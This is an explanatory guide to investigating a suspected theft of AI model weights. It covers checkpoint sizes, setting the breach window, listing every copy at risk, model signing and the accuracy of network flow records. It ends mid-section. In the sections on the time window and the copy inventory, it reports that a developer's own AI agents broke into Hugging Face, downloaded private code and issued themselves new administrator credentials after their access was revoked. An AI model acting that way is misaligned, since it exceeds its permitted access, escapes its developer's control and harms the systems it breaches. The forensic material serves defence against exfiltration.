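# Establishing whether a model checkpoint was stolen, and which one, after a suspected breach

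## Model checkpoints, their size and what breach investigators must establish

A model checkpoint is the set of files that hold an AI model's learned numbers at one moment. Developers save checkpoints throughout training so that a run can restart after a crash, and they load a finished one onto servers to answer users' requests. Anyone with a copy of the right files and enough hardware can run the model, and the developer can't control how they use it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which announced security measures for the company's Claude Opus 4 model, says the numbers need guarding because a thief could use the model "without deployment protections", meaning without the filters that block dangerous requests.

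When a developer finds an intruder in its systems, it has to work out whether a checkpoint was copied out, which one, and how much of it. A large developer has many checkpoints, because it keeps successive versions of a model, the same version in several formats, and backups of all of them. A checkpoint is often larger than a terabyte (TB, a trillion bytes). Copying that much data out takes far more time and bandwidth than copying a password or a page of source code, and it tends to leave traces in several sets of logs.

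### Parameters, precision and file size

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts and that the model combines with its input to produce each piece of output. The parameters of a trained model are its weights. Precision is the number of bits a file uses for each one: at 16 bits a parameter takes 2 bytes, at 8 bits it takes 1, and at 4 bits half a byte. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run, usually at a small cost in quality, so developers often train at one precision and serve users at another. The size of the files follows from a multiplication:

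size = parameters × bytes per parameter

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. An investigator who looks only for a 2 TB transfer could miss the theft of the same model in a smaller format.

The formula closely predicts the size of GLM-5.3, a model with 753.3 billion parameters that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026. Its *GLM-5.3* record on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish model files, lists 751.2 billion parameters at 8 bits and 2.1 billion at 16 bits. The formula gives 755.4 gigabytes (GB), and the site stores 755.7 GB. Most of the 0.3 GB difference is probably scale factors, extra numbers that restore the 8-bit values to their proper range. One 4-byte factor for each block of 128 by 128 weights would take up about 0.18 GB. JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*, a third-party conversion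 of the model, puts the 16-bit original at about 1.5 TB, which also matches the formula.

Parameter count predicts file size less closely at 4 bits. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*. Those weights should take up 1.4 TB, but the files listed on Hugging Face total 1.56 TB, or 11 percent more. The programmer Simon Willison gives the same total in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The 4-bit format also stores a scale factor for every 32 weights, which raises the estimate to about 1.49 TB. The rest is presumably parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

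An investigator should therefore take sizes from the developer's own storage where the files still exist, and use the formula for copies that no longer exist or that an intruder might have made. Two versions can be hard to tell apart even by exact size. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) lists the April 2026 release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another large Chinese model, at 865 GB, and his *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026) lists the August version at 893 GB, a difference of about 3 percent.

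### Why training state is several times larger

Running a model requires only its weights, but continuing to train it also requires the values stored by the optimizer, the procedure that sets how far each parameter moves at each step. The weights and these values together make up the training state. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the recent corrections and one of their squares. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering training runs after failures, gives the usual total of 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 4 for a full-precision master copy that keeps small updates from being lost to rounding, and 8 for Adam's two averages. The trillion-parameter model therefore has a training state of 14 TB.

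*LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same total as a ratio, at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. It explains that developers accept this size because training can restart with large spikes or noisy updates if a checkpoint leaves out the optimizer's averages.

Fourteen bytes per parameter is typical, but developers vary it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes software that reduces this to 12 bytes by leaving the 16-bit weights out of the checkpoint and rebuilding them from the master copy on loading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses 12 bytes in estimating that a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 840 GB per checkpoint. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing Adam's averages in 4 bytes or even 2 instead of 8. If a checkpoint keeps them in that form, 14 bytes becomes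 10 or 8. Some sources give a figure of 16 bytes, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) shows includes 2 bytes for gradients, the corrections that a processor holds in memory during a training step. Checkpoints normally don't need gradients, so an investigator who used the 16-byte figure would overestimate the size of the files.

Investigators can also misjudge a checkpoint's size by confusing gibibytes with gigabytes. A gibibyte (GiB) is 2^30 bytes, about 7 percent more than a gigabyte (GB). The Olmo-core paper measured the checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model at 1,863 GiB, which is about 2,000 GB. Storage tools often report sizes in gibibytes and network tools in gigabytes, and the mismatch is larger than the gap between the two DeepSeek versions.

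### Shards and the places where copies sit

Developers split a checkpoint into many files, or shards. During training the model is spread over a large number of processors, and each process writes its own shard in parallel, which is much faster than sending everything through one machine. The shards tend to be similar in size. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) reports tests in which the amount of checkpoint data per processor stayed nearly constant from small models to large ones. Published weights come in shards too. Most of Kimi K3's 96 shards are about 17 GB each, and DeepSeek's page for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists many files of 13.9 GB.

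Copies of the same model can have different numbers of shards. Z.ai's official 8-bit release of GLM-5.3 has 141 shards, while JANGQ-AI's conversion has 282, though the two are almost the same total size.

Copies of a checkpoint usually sit in four kinds of place. A training run often writes first to the cluster file system, the shared storage that every machine in the training cluster can read. Longer-term copies go to an object store, a cloud storage service that holds files as named objects. Inference servers, the machines that answer users, hold the weights without the optimizer's values, often at reduced precision. Backups may hold any of these. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) singles out inference servers because they have to send out large volumes of data all day for the service to work. It also mentions development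 environments and stolen backups as routes for theft.

Where a checkpoint was stored limits both what an intruder could have taken and what logs exist. An object store can log the account and object name for every request, if someone has enabled that logging. Many cluster file systems don't record individual reads.

### Four events that can leave records

A theft of weights can involve four events. Different records bear on each.

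| Event | What happens | Records that may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | An account or program opens the checkpoint's shards | Storage audit trail: the log of who read, wrote or copied which stored object, and when |
| Gathering, or staging | Someone collects, compresses, splits or moves the files before sending them | Disk-use history, file timestamps and process logs on the machine involved |
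| Sending | The data crosses a boundary on its way out | Flow records, counters on network equipment, cloud bills |
| Reappearance | Someone outside holds or runs the model | Seized servers, offers for sale, online posts, a rival service that behaves like the stolen model |

Neither a flow record nor an audit trail is enough alone to establish that a checkpoint was stolen. A flow record gives the endpoints, times, packets and bytes of one network conversation, but not its content. Investigators can use it to establish that a terabyte went to an unfamiliar address, but not whether that terabyte was a checkpoint or something else, such as video. An audit trail lists the objects that were read, but training jobs and inference servers read checkpoints constantly, and a read doesn't show that the data left the network. Investigators have stronger evidence when the two records match, for instance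 when an account the intruder controlled read every shard on a Tuesday night and a transfer of matching size left the network in the same hours.

Sometimes there are fewer than four events to find. An intruder with a stolen cloud credential may download the checkpoint straight from the object store. Reading and sending are then a single request, there is no gathering, and the data never crosses the developer's network equipment. Investigators who report egress, meaning data leaving a defined boundary, therefore need to state the boundary each time, which may be a single host, a cloud account or a whole data center. A copy from the object store to an office machine, for example, is egress from the cloud account but not from the company. Reappearance is the most persuasive of the four events, but it may happen months later or never, since a thief who only wants to run the model in private has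 no reason to show it to anyone.

### How long a transfer takes

Transfer time is size divided by rate. Network rates are in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so the size has to be multiplied by eight first:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second

For the trillion-parameter model this gives:

| Rate | 1 TB (8-bit weights) | 2 TB (16-bit weights) | 14 TB (training state) |
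|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 160 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 1.9 days | 13 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 19 days | 130 days |

These are minimum times at each rate. Slow disks, protocol overhead and the connection at the far end all add to them.

At the top of the table, the transfer finishes before anyone can read an alert, and the investigator is looking for a short, tall spike in traffic. At the bottom, the transfer is slow enough that it may look like ordinary traffic, and it lasts longer than some logs are kept. Rinberg and colleagues similarly distinguish fast leaks, leaks over days or weeks that a response team has time to stop, and leaks over months or years, by the end of which the model may have lost its value. Anthropic has tried to slow thieves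 down with egress bandwidth controls, which cap the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold weights and so make large files slow to steal.

Investigators can also use the formula in reverse to find the most data a link could have carried in a given time, and they may use it this way more often. A link limited to 10 Mbit/s can carry at most 3.24 TB in 30 days. If that link was the only way out and the intruder had 30 days, they could have taken the 16-bit weights but not a full training state of 14 TB, even if some logs are missing.

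### Three questions and two bounds

Investigators have to establish whether any data left, how much, and which checkpoint was taken. They can rarely determine the amount exactly, because records have gaps and the intruder's traffic is mixed with everyone else's, but they can usually give a range. The lower bound is the amount that must have left, given the records, and the upper bound is the most that could have.

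Suppose flow records show 0.3 TB going to an address that the investigator has tied to the intruder, which sets the lower bound on how much data was taken. The records also have a one-hour gap, on a link that carries at most 1 Gbit/s, so another 0.45 TB could have left unseen. If the link was the only way out, and the investigator can account for all the other traffic in the records, the upper bound is 0.75 TB. Unless it was compressed, the 8-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model, at 1 TB, could not have left whole, but a 4-bit copy, at 0.5 TB, could have. If the gap were three hours, with the same evidence about the intruder, the upper bound would be 1.65 TB and the 8-bit copy could have left whole.

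A lower bound above zero shows that something left, but a lower bound of zero shows very little, since it may only mean that nobody was logging. To say that no checkpoint left, the investigator needs an upper bound smaller than any copy worth taking, including smaller or incomplete ones. The third question depends on both bounds, because the investigator can rule out the theft of a whole copy of any checkpoint whose size falls outside the range.

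### What is on the public record

Investigators have little published experience to draw on, because as of early December 2026 no theft of the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) appears to have been publicly confirmed. Much of what is called model theft does not involve taking weights. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based firms were using distillation to extract the abilities of American models on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). In distillation, a firm sends huge numbers of queries to a model and trains its own on the answers. The firm never copies a checkpoint file, so the methods for tracing one do not apply.

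AI companies have been breached before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report in which OpenAI said its own AI agents had breached Hugging Face, run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how its technology was designed. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

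That choice makes the lack of known cases weak evidence that there have been none. KQED pointed out in July 2026 that no mandatory public disclosure rules were in force for AI agents escaping their developers' containment, unlike for ordinary data breaches in California. A developer that lost a checkpoint might have its own reasons for keeping quiet.

Much of the method for investigating a weight theft therefore comes from general breach forensics, which developed around thefts of customer databases, email archives and documents. A checkpoint is usually much larger than any of those, and the developer can often give its exact size in bytes.

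## Setting the time window and listing every copy that could have been taken

Before investigators can compare file sizes, they have to establish the time window, which is the period when the intruder could have copied files. They also need a candidate table with a row for every checkpoint copy the intruder could have taken during that window. A longer window usually means a longer table because it includes copies that the developer has since deleted.

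### When the window opens

The window starts at the earliest access the evidence allows, which is often long before the first alert. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes the Hugging Face breach, in which the intruders were the company's own AI agents. The alert that triggered the company's response came on July 19, but the report's table of events starts 90 days earlier, on April 20, when agents first wrote a file to an internal server for software packages. Alerts on June 27 and July 5 had led only to narrower investigations.

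Writing a file to a package server takes much less access than reading model weights. An investigator looking for stolen weights might therefore prefer to start from a later date, such as June 26, when OpenAI says the agents first had administrator access to that server. This is safe only if the evidence shows that the intruder couldn't have reached the weights sooner.

A breach often has no clear first event. If the intruder already appears in the oldest surviving log, they got in before that log begins, and the investigator has to start the window at a date before which access was impossible. For example, an intruder can't have used a stolen credential before the developer issued it. Each such date applies to only one route of access, so if there are several possible routes, the window starts at the earliest of their dates.

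Later discoveries tend to move the start of the window earlier. In 2025 Google researchers warned of a widespread data theft campaign that used stolen access tokens from Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft. The following month, according to CyberScoop, Salesloft reported in its most detailed findings up to that point that the intruder had been in its GitHub account, where it kept source code, from March to June. The Record's *Salesloft* also reports that the intruder downloaded code and added a guest user.

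When investigators find a guest user, they can search for it in the logs and trace its logins, which may lead to another account with a longer history. They then search for that account too, and repeat this until a full pass through the logs finds nothing earlier. Each time the start of the window moves back, they add the copies that existed during the extra days to the candidate table.

### When the window closes

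The window closes when the developer has verified that the intruder can no longer get in, which may be well after the last suspicious event. In 2025, suspected Chinese state-sponsored attackers hijacked the updates of Notepad++, a text editor. They lost access to its hosting server on September 2, when the hosting provider updated the server's kernel and firmware. Security experts believe the attacks stopped on November 10, according to Forrester's *When A Hosting Provider Becomes A Hostile Provider*. But the attackers still had valid credentials for internal services until December 2, the provider said in Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*.

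A theft investigation would have to use December 2 as the end of the window, because the attackers could have come back at any time until then. The length of the window matters for checkpoints because even a link limited to 10 Mbit/s can carry 9.8 TB in the 91 days between the first date and the last.

Revoking known credentials may not end an intruder's access. OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on July 5 and revoked the agents' credentials, but by July 8 agents were reaching the internet through the rebuilt server. On July 19, other agents found signing-key material that earlier activity had left in openly readable storage and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. To verify that the intruder has lost access, a developer has to replace every key the intruder could have read, remove every account they created, and check that the old credentials fail. A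 failed attempt to return is also good evidence, but only for the route the intruder tried, as when the Notepad++ provider saw the attackers retry a vulnerability it had fixed.

### Clock errors and time zones

Logs from different machines often show different times for the same moment. Simon explains in *When Time Lies* that the most widely used format for system logs records the month, day and time of an event but no year or time zone. In his example, the same moment is stamped 01:59:50 on a web server on the US Pacific coast, 09:59:50 on a firewall in Britain and 15:29:50 on a log server in India.

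In winter, the American, British and Indian entries all convert to 09:59:50 UTC, the international reference time. In summer, the American and British entries convert to 08:59:50, while the Indian one still converts to 09:59:50 because India doesn't change its clocks. For two or three weeks in March, the United States is on summer time and Britain isn't, so only the American entry converts to 08:59:50. An investigator who doesn't know the date and location of each entry can't tell whether the entries record one event or two an hour apart.

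At 10 Gbit/s, an hour is enough to send 4.5 TB, more than twice the size of a trillion-parameter model's 16-bit weights. A one-hour error in the timestamps can make a transfer appear to come before the file reads that supplied it, and the investigator may wrongly treat the two as unrelated.

Simon describes several other problems with timestamps. Windows stores event times in UTC, but many tools convert them to local time on export without marking the change. Some firewalls record only the time since their last restart. Governments also change time zone rules. British Columbia decided in March 2026 to stop changing its clocks, so a machine there with outdated time zone data would be off by an hour this winter.

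Converting timestamps to UTC doesn't correct a clock that runs fast or slow. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* suggests choosing one machine as the reference, finding events that appear in both its log and another machine's, and plotting the two sets of times against each other. The investigator can subtract a constant gap, but a growing gap needs a correction that grows with it. Suppose a server's clock is 40 seconds ahead on day 1 and 100 seconds ahead on day 11. It gains 6 seconds a day, so the investigator should subtract 70 seconds from an entry logged on day 6. Where some error remains, the investigator should widen the window at both ends by the largest possible error.

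### Building the candidate table

The table includes every copy that existed at any point during the window. Each location gets its own row, even when the files are identical, because the people who could read the copy and the logs that cover it differ by location.

| Entry | Use in the investigation |
|---|---|
| Name and training step (the number of updates training had made) | Ties the copy to one version of the model |
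| Precision, exact bytes and shard count | Gives the size of a whole copy and of its parts |
| Creation and deletion dates | Shows whether the copy existed when data left |
| Location | Narrows down the logs and network routes to check |
| Who could read it | Shows whether the intruder's accounts could open the files |
| Encryption key, and who could use it | Shows whether the thief could decrypt what they took |
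| File hashes (short fingerprints computed from the contents) | Identifies a file if one turns up later |

The list of readers should describe permissions as they stood during the window, because an intruder may have changed them and responders usually tighten them afterwards. The encryption entry also needs care, because many object stores decrypt files automatically for any account with the right permissions. Encryption doesn't protect the weights from a thief who has taken over such an account. It protects them only if the thief got the encrypted files some other way, such as from a stolen backup disk, and never got the key.

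Deleted copies can make up most of the table. Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every six hours and keeps only the latest three. The disk holds three checkpoints now, but 243 existed at some point during a 60-day window, counting the three there at the start. Investigators can put these in one row with a range of dates if their sizes, location and permissions are the same. Some storage services keep deleted files recoverable for a while, so the deletion date that counts for those files is the first day nobody could restore them.

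### Copies that developers forget

The release copy of the weights in the main object store is easy to find, but there may be others. An evaluation team may have exported the same weights to its own storage for a week of tests and never removed them. Inference servers often cache weights on local disk so that they can restart quickly, and the cache may remain after the developer retires the model. Automatic replication can put copies in other regions under a rule an engineer set years ago, and a backup system copies whatever is in the folders it covers.

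Cloud partners hold other copies. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights during inference, notes that inference has to run on rented processors, in shared data centers and across many locations, while training tends to stay on purpose-built clusters. Inference checkpoints also stay unchanged through millions of requests, which gives an intruder a long time to find one. For these copies, the developer may have to find out from the partner who could read the files and what logs exist.

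Derivative models also need their own rows, including versions at lower precision and versions that the developer trained further for a special task. A version trained further is usually as large as the original and may be just as useful to a thief.

Teams may forget some of the copies they hold, so besides asking them, investigators can check storage bills, replication settings and the records of past computing jobs. They can also search every storage account for files that match the known shard sizes, which can find unaltered copies whatever their names.

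A list can still be incomplete. In July 2026, while containing its own models rather than investigating a theft of weights, OpenAI had to find every running copy from the family of research models whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. By July 23, all workloads using the family "were reported shut down", and the company had locked down the weights. On July 29, it identified another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut that down too.

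OpenAI doesn't explain why the first count missed that checkpoint. The case is still relevant to theft because the count missed a checkpoint that was running, even though the company had full access to its own systems and every reason to hurry. An unused copy on a disk has no traffic and would presumably be harder to find. If a copy is missing from the table, investigators of a theft could identify the wrong checkpoint as stolen or wrongly conclude that none matches. They should treat the table as provisional and record when they last searched for new copies.

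OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing their encryption keys. These steps are sensible for containment but can destroy evidence, so someone should record each copy's location, dates and permissions before anyone moves it.

### Signed manifests and hash lists

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256. In practice, files that differ by even one bit have different hashes. A manifest lists every file in a checkpoint with its hash. The developer can sign the manifest with a cryptographic key so that anyone can check who issued it and whether it has changed since.

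The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends one signed manifest for a whole model, because separate signatures on each file can become inconsistent. For large models, it recommends hashing each file individually so that many processors can share the work. For extremely large models, it recommends hashing portions of files. It also describes a root hash, a single value that identifies the whole model.

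The hash lists are tiny compared with the weights. With one hash per shard, the list for a 206-shard checkpoint takes up about 6.6 kilobytes. Hashing every 64-megabyte piece of a 1.03 TB checkpoint produces about half a megabyte of hashes and would let investigators identify a fragment of a shard, as long as it contained one whole piece. Someone has to compute the hashes while the files still exist, so for a deleted checkpoint, an old manifest may be the only source.

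The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file, stored beside the model, that contains a list of the model's files, their hashes and a signature over the whole list. Developers can sign with their existing keys or use Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived signing certificates.

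The software reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) dates version 1.1.1 to October 10, 2025 and still classes the package as alpha, an early stage of development. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast from July, project lead Mihai Maruseac said version 1.2 would come soon. Version 2 is waiting for a new file format. Each signature file can currently hold only one statement about a model, so a model that has been changed many times could end up with dozens of files. The new format would hold all of these statements in one file, including statements that one model is a lower-precision version of another. This would help investigators, who otherwise have to work out the derivative models themselves.

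So far, mostly publishers of models have adopted signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, and Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has worked with the project to sign models on upload. But a theft investigation is more likely to concern unpublished checkpoints. The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to sign as early as possible and to sign again whenever they retrain a model or change its precision. A developer that did this internally would have much of the candidate table before a breach.

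Model signing can help date checkpoints, although it is designed to reveal tampering and neither prevents nor records copying. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that each signature also goes into a transparency log, a record of signing events. A log entry shows that a checkpoint existed by a certain time. This evidence is stronger if the log sits outside the systems the intruder reached.

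### The worked case

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the worked case has to be invented.

A developer has a model with one trillion parameters. On October 20 an alert reveals an intruder, and investigators first trace the activity back to October 18. A week later they find that the intruder had used a stolen login as early as September 1. At the end of October 30 the developer confirms that the intruder no longer has access, so the window is 60 days. All times are in UTC.

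With the earlier start, investigators can rule out fewer copies. If the only way out were a link limited to 10 Mbit/s, at most 1.4 TB could have left in the 13 days from October 18, too little for the 16-bit weights. Sixty days would allow 6.5 TB, enough for any copy listed below except the full training state.

| Copy | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Training state | 14 TB | Cluster file system |
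| 16-bit export | 2.0 TB | Evaluation team's object store |
| Current 8-bit serving copy | 1.03 TB | Main object store |
| Last month's 8-bit checkpoint | 1.03 TB | Main object store |
| 4-bit copy | 0.56 TB | Main object store |

The 8-bit copies are slightly larger than 1 TB because the developer keeps 3 percent of the parameters at 16 bits. The 4-bit copy is larger than 0.5 TB for a similar reason and because it includes scale factors.

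The developer still has both 8-bit copies, the current one from October 2 and last month's from September 3. Each is split into 206 shards of 5 GB. The two versions have the same number of parameters in the same format, so every file in one has a counterpart of exactly the same size in the other. The hashes of matching shards differ unless the shard's weights didn't change during the month of training between the two versions.

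## Measuring how much data left from network flow records

Once investigators know the sizes of the copies at risk, they can look for an outbound transfer large enough to contain one. Flow records are a good place to start because they can cover every machine behind a router, including machines nobody suspected. In the worked case, they show 1.10 TB going to one unfamiliar address over 9 days, an average of about 11 Mbit/s. The reliability of that total depends on how the equipment made the records and what it left out.

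### How routers make flow records

*Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass one point in a network during some period and share certain properties. These are usually the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol, so the two directions of a conversation are separate flows.

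*Flow Monitoring Explained* (Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues, 2014) describes how a router turns packets into flow records. The router keeps a table with an entry for each active flow, and every packet adds to that entry's packet and byte counts. The router sends the totals to a storage server when a packet closes the connection or when no packet has arrived within the idle timeout, typically 15 seconds to 5 minutes. If the flow continues, the router sends the totals after an active timeout of 2 to 30 minutes and restarts the count.

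A long transfer appears as many records. With a 30-minute active timeout, one connection that stays open for 9 days produces at least 432 of them. At 11 Mbit/s, each record accounts for about 2.5 GB, which is unremarkable in a data center. Investigators who sort the records by size and read from the top could miss the transfer, so they should first add up the bytes for each destination.

Two common formats that work this way are NetFlow, from Cisco, and IPFIX, an open standard based on NetFlow version 9. The older NetFlow version 5 can't monitor IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, so a router that exports only version 5 has no record of IPv6 transfers.

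sFlow has no flow table. The device picks packets at random and sends the beginning of each one to a server, along with the sampling rate, and the server estimates the totals. NetFlow and IPFIX can count every packet, but busy routers often sample for them too. Cloudflare's *Recommended sampling rate* describes rates from 1 packet in 100 to 1 in 4,000, with the sparser rates for networks that carry more traffic.

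Flow records take up little storage. Hofstede and colleagues stored about 1 GB of unsampled records for a day in which 2.1 TB of traffic passed between a Dutch university and the national research network.

### What cloud flow logs leave out

Cloud providers make their own flow logs, and each provider's logs have different gaps.

On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, one record covers up to 10 minutes of a flow by default, or up to 1 minute if the customer chooses that or uses newer hardware. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, a status field reads NODATA when there was no traffic and SKIPDATA when AWS failed to capture some records because of a capacity limit or an internal error. Both kinds of line show a dash instead of a byte count, so an investigator who filters out lines without a count also removes the evidence of missing data. One SKIPDATA line can stand for several flows, according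 to AWS's *Flow log record examples*. If an interface can carry 10 Gbit/s, up to 750 GB could go unrecorded in a skipped 10-minute interval, which is more than the size of the 4-bit copy in the worked case.

AWS's *Flow log limitations* also lists traffic that the logs never include. Most of it is housekeeping, such as clock synchronization. The two omissions that matter more in a theft investigation are traffic between a private endpoint and a Network Load Balancer, which spreads connections across servers, and lookups sent to Amazon's own DNS server, which translates domain names into addresses. Investigators need some other record of both.

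Google Cloud samples packets, then samples the log entries made from them. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs*, the packet sampling rate depends on how busy the physical host is, and customers can't change it. Sachs and Raz (2025), in *VPC Flow Logs*, give examples ranging from every packet on a quiet host to 1 in 1,000 on a very busy one. Google then keeps either half or all of the log entries by default, depending on which API the customer used to turn on logging. It scales up the counts to make up for what it discarded.

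Sachs and Raz estimate that if Google keeps all the entries, the reported count for 1 million packets should be within 1 percent of the truth on a typical host and within 5 percent on one of the busiest, at 95 percent confidence. For 10,000 packets, the margins are 7 and 54 percent. A terabyte sent in full-size packets is about 700 million packets, so the error would be about 1 percent or less even on a very busy host.

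When a customer keeps only half the entries, Sachs and Raz advise halving the packet count before looking up the accuracy. That should work if the traffic is spread over many entries. But an entry can cover up to 15 minutes (the default is 5 seconds), so a fast transfer over one connection might fit in a single entry. The customer would then have a 50% chance of having no record of the transfer.

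Google's logs can also overstate how much data left. They sample outbound packets before the firewall filters them, so an entry may include packets the firewall blocked.

According to Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs*, Azure writes an entry when a flow begins, adds traffic statistics every five minutes while it continues, and writes a last entry when it ends. The logs can't record traffic at a private endpoint, so that record has to come from the machine at the other end. If a customer turns on logging only at the gateway to ExpressRoute, Microsoft's private circuits into Azure, the logs miss outbound flows from virtual machines to the circuit. *Azure ExpressRoute Traffic Collector* describes a separate service that covers these circuits but only samples their traffic.

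Azure's logging also stops if a customer who manages their own encryption keys changes the key on the storage account that holds the logs. Someone then has to turn logging off and on again to restart it. Responders often change keys in a hurry after a breach, so they could accidentally stop the logging while the intruder is still in the network.

### How far off a sampled total can be

Phaal and Panchen derive the error of a sampled count in *Packet Sampling Basics*. If the device picks packets at random, the number of sampled packets that belong to the traffic of interest follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. This part of the argument rests on earlier work by Jedwab and colleagues.

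Suppose N packets cross the network, the device samples n of them, and c of the samples belong to the transfer. The best estimate of the transfer's size in packets is N × c ÷ n. When there are many samples, the binomial distribution is close to a normal one, in which 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. As a percentage of the estimate, the error at 95 percent confidence is then:

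percentage error = 196 × √((1 − c/n) ÷ c)

The term in the inner brackets is never more than 1, which gives a simpler limit that needs only the number of samples from the transfer:

percentage error ≤ 196 × √(1/c)

Slides from a 2002 meeting of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, give the formula in this second form. In Phaal and Panchen's example, a device samples 2,500 packets out of a million and finds that 1,000 carry voice calls. The estimate is 400,000 voice packets, with an error of 4.8 percent by the full formula and 6.2 percent by the simpler one.

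The simpler formula doesn't contain the sampling rate or the total traffic, which matter only through the number of samples they produce. With 1-in-4,096 sampling and packets of 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum on the internet, it gives:

| Data sent | Packets | Expected samples | Error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 TB | 733 million | 179,000 | 0.5% |
| 5 GB | 3.3 million | 814 | 7% |
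| 1 GB | 667,000 | 163 | 15% |
| 100 MB | 67,000 | 16 | 49% |
| 6 MB | 4,096 | 1 | Too few samples for the formula |

Sampling measures large transfers well and can miss small ones. A 6 MB transfer has a 37 percent chance of producing no samples. If an address has no samples, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that it received less than about 18 MB, which is a tiny fraction of a checkpoint but enough to hold passwords or source code.

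Sampled flow records measure a slow transfer as accurately as a fast one of the same size, provided the investigator adds up the whole period. The transfer in the worked case averaged about 5 GB an hour. At this sampling rate, one hour's total would be accurate to within 7 percent, a day's to within 1.4 percent, and the nine-day total to within 0.5 percent, an error of about 5 GB. These figures do not show whether anyone would notice the transfer among normal traffic.

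The formula applies to packet counts, and byte estimates are less certain when packet sizes vary. Sachs and Raz account for this by replacing the 1 under the square root with 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the packet sizes divided by their average. If the standard deviation equals the average, the error rises by about 40 percent. Most packets in a bulk transfer are full-size, so the correction is usually small.

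The formula also assumes random sampling. *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance* (2007) reports that routers nearly always took every Nth packet instead, and that sampling could severely distort some traffic statistics. Taking every Nth packet could give a wrong estimate if the traffic has a regular pattern that lines up with the sampling. This seems unlikely to matter much for a terabyte mixed in with other traffic, but the investigator should find out which method the router used.

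Forgetting to scale up the samples causes a much larger error. Netdata's *Anti-patterns and pitfalls* warns against reading raw byte counts from a sampling router as real traffic. At a sampling rate of 1 in 4,096, the raw count for the 1.10 TB transfer would be about 269 MB, and an investigator looking for a checkpoint would probably dismiss it.

### Errors in the counts

Even when a router counts every packet, the records can be wrong. In *Characterization of accuracy problems in NetFlow data and approaches to handle them*, Kögel (2010) compared records from three routers with a five-day packet capture on a path between two European cities. One router counted packets correctly but rounded the byte counts of very small packets up to 46 bytes, which hardly affects a transfer made of 1,500-byte packets. Another router's clock differed from the capture's by more than ten minutes, which would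 matter when matching a transfer to file reads.

Flow records can undercount large transfers. BugZero, a site that lists software defects, describes a defect in Cisco equipment that occurs when NetFlow is configured with short byte counters. A counter restarts from zero just before 4 GB, and the earlier count is lost. With a 30-minute active timeout, a steady transfer at 11 Mbit/s would stay below that limit, but one at 100 Mbit/s would send 22.5 GB and be recorded as about 1 GB. Before relying on a total, the investigator should check the counter setting, or check whether any record in the whole data set exceeds 4 GB.

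Records can also go missing because routers commonly send them by a method that doesn't resend lost messages. Hofstede and colleagues explain that NetFlow version 5 and IPFIX number the flow records, so a jump in the numbering gives an estimate of how many are missing. Version 9 numbers only the messages, each of which can hold many records. In all three, the numbering can't reveal packets that the router never counted because its flow table was full.

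In *NetFlow Data Artifacts*, Hofstede, Drago and colleagues studied six devices that export flow records and found errors like these across several vendors. *Uncovering Artifacts of Flow Measurement Tools* found gaps in records from Juniper routers, including the ones that supplied much of the data used in network research.

Kögel's remedy was to keep a profile of each router's known errors. An investigator can start such a profile after a breach by sending a file of known size through the same router and comparing the flow record with the file's size. The test has to use the router settings in force during the breach window, since responders may have changed them.

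### Turning records into an upper bound

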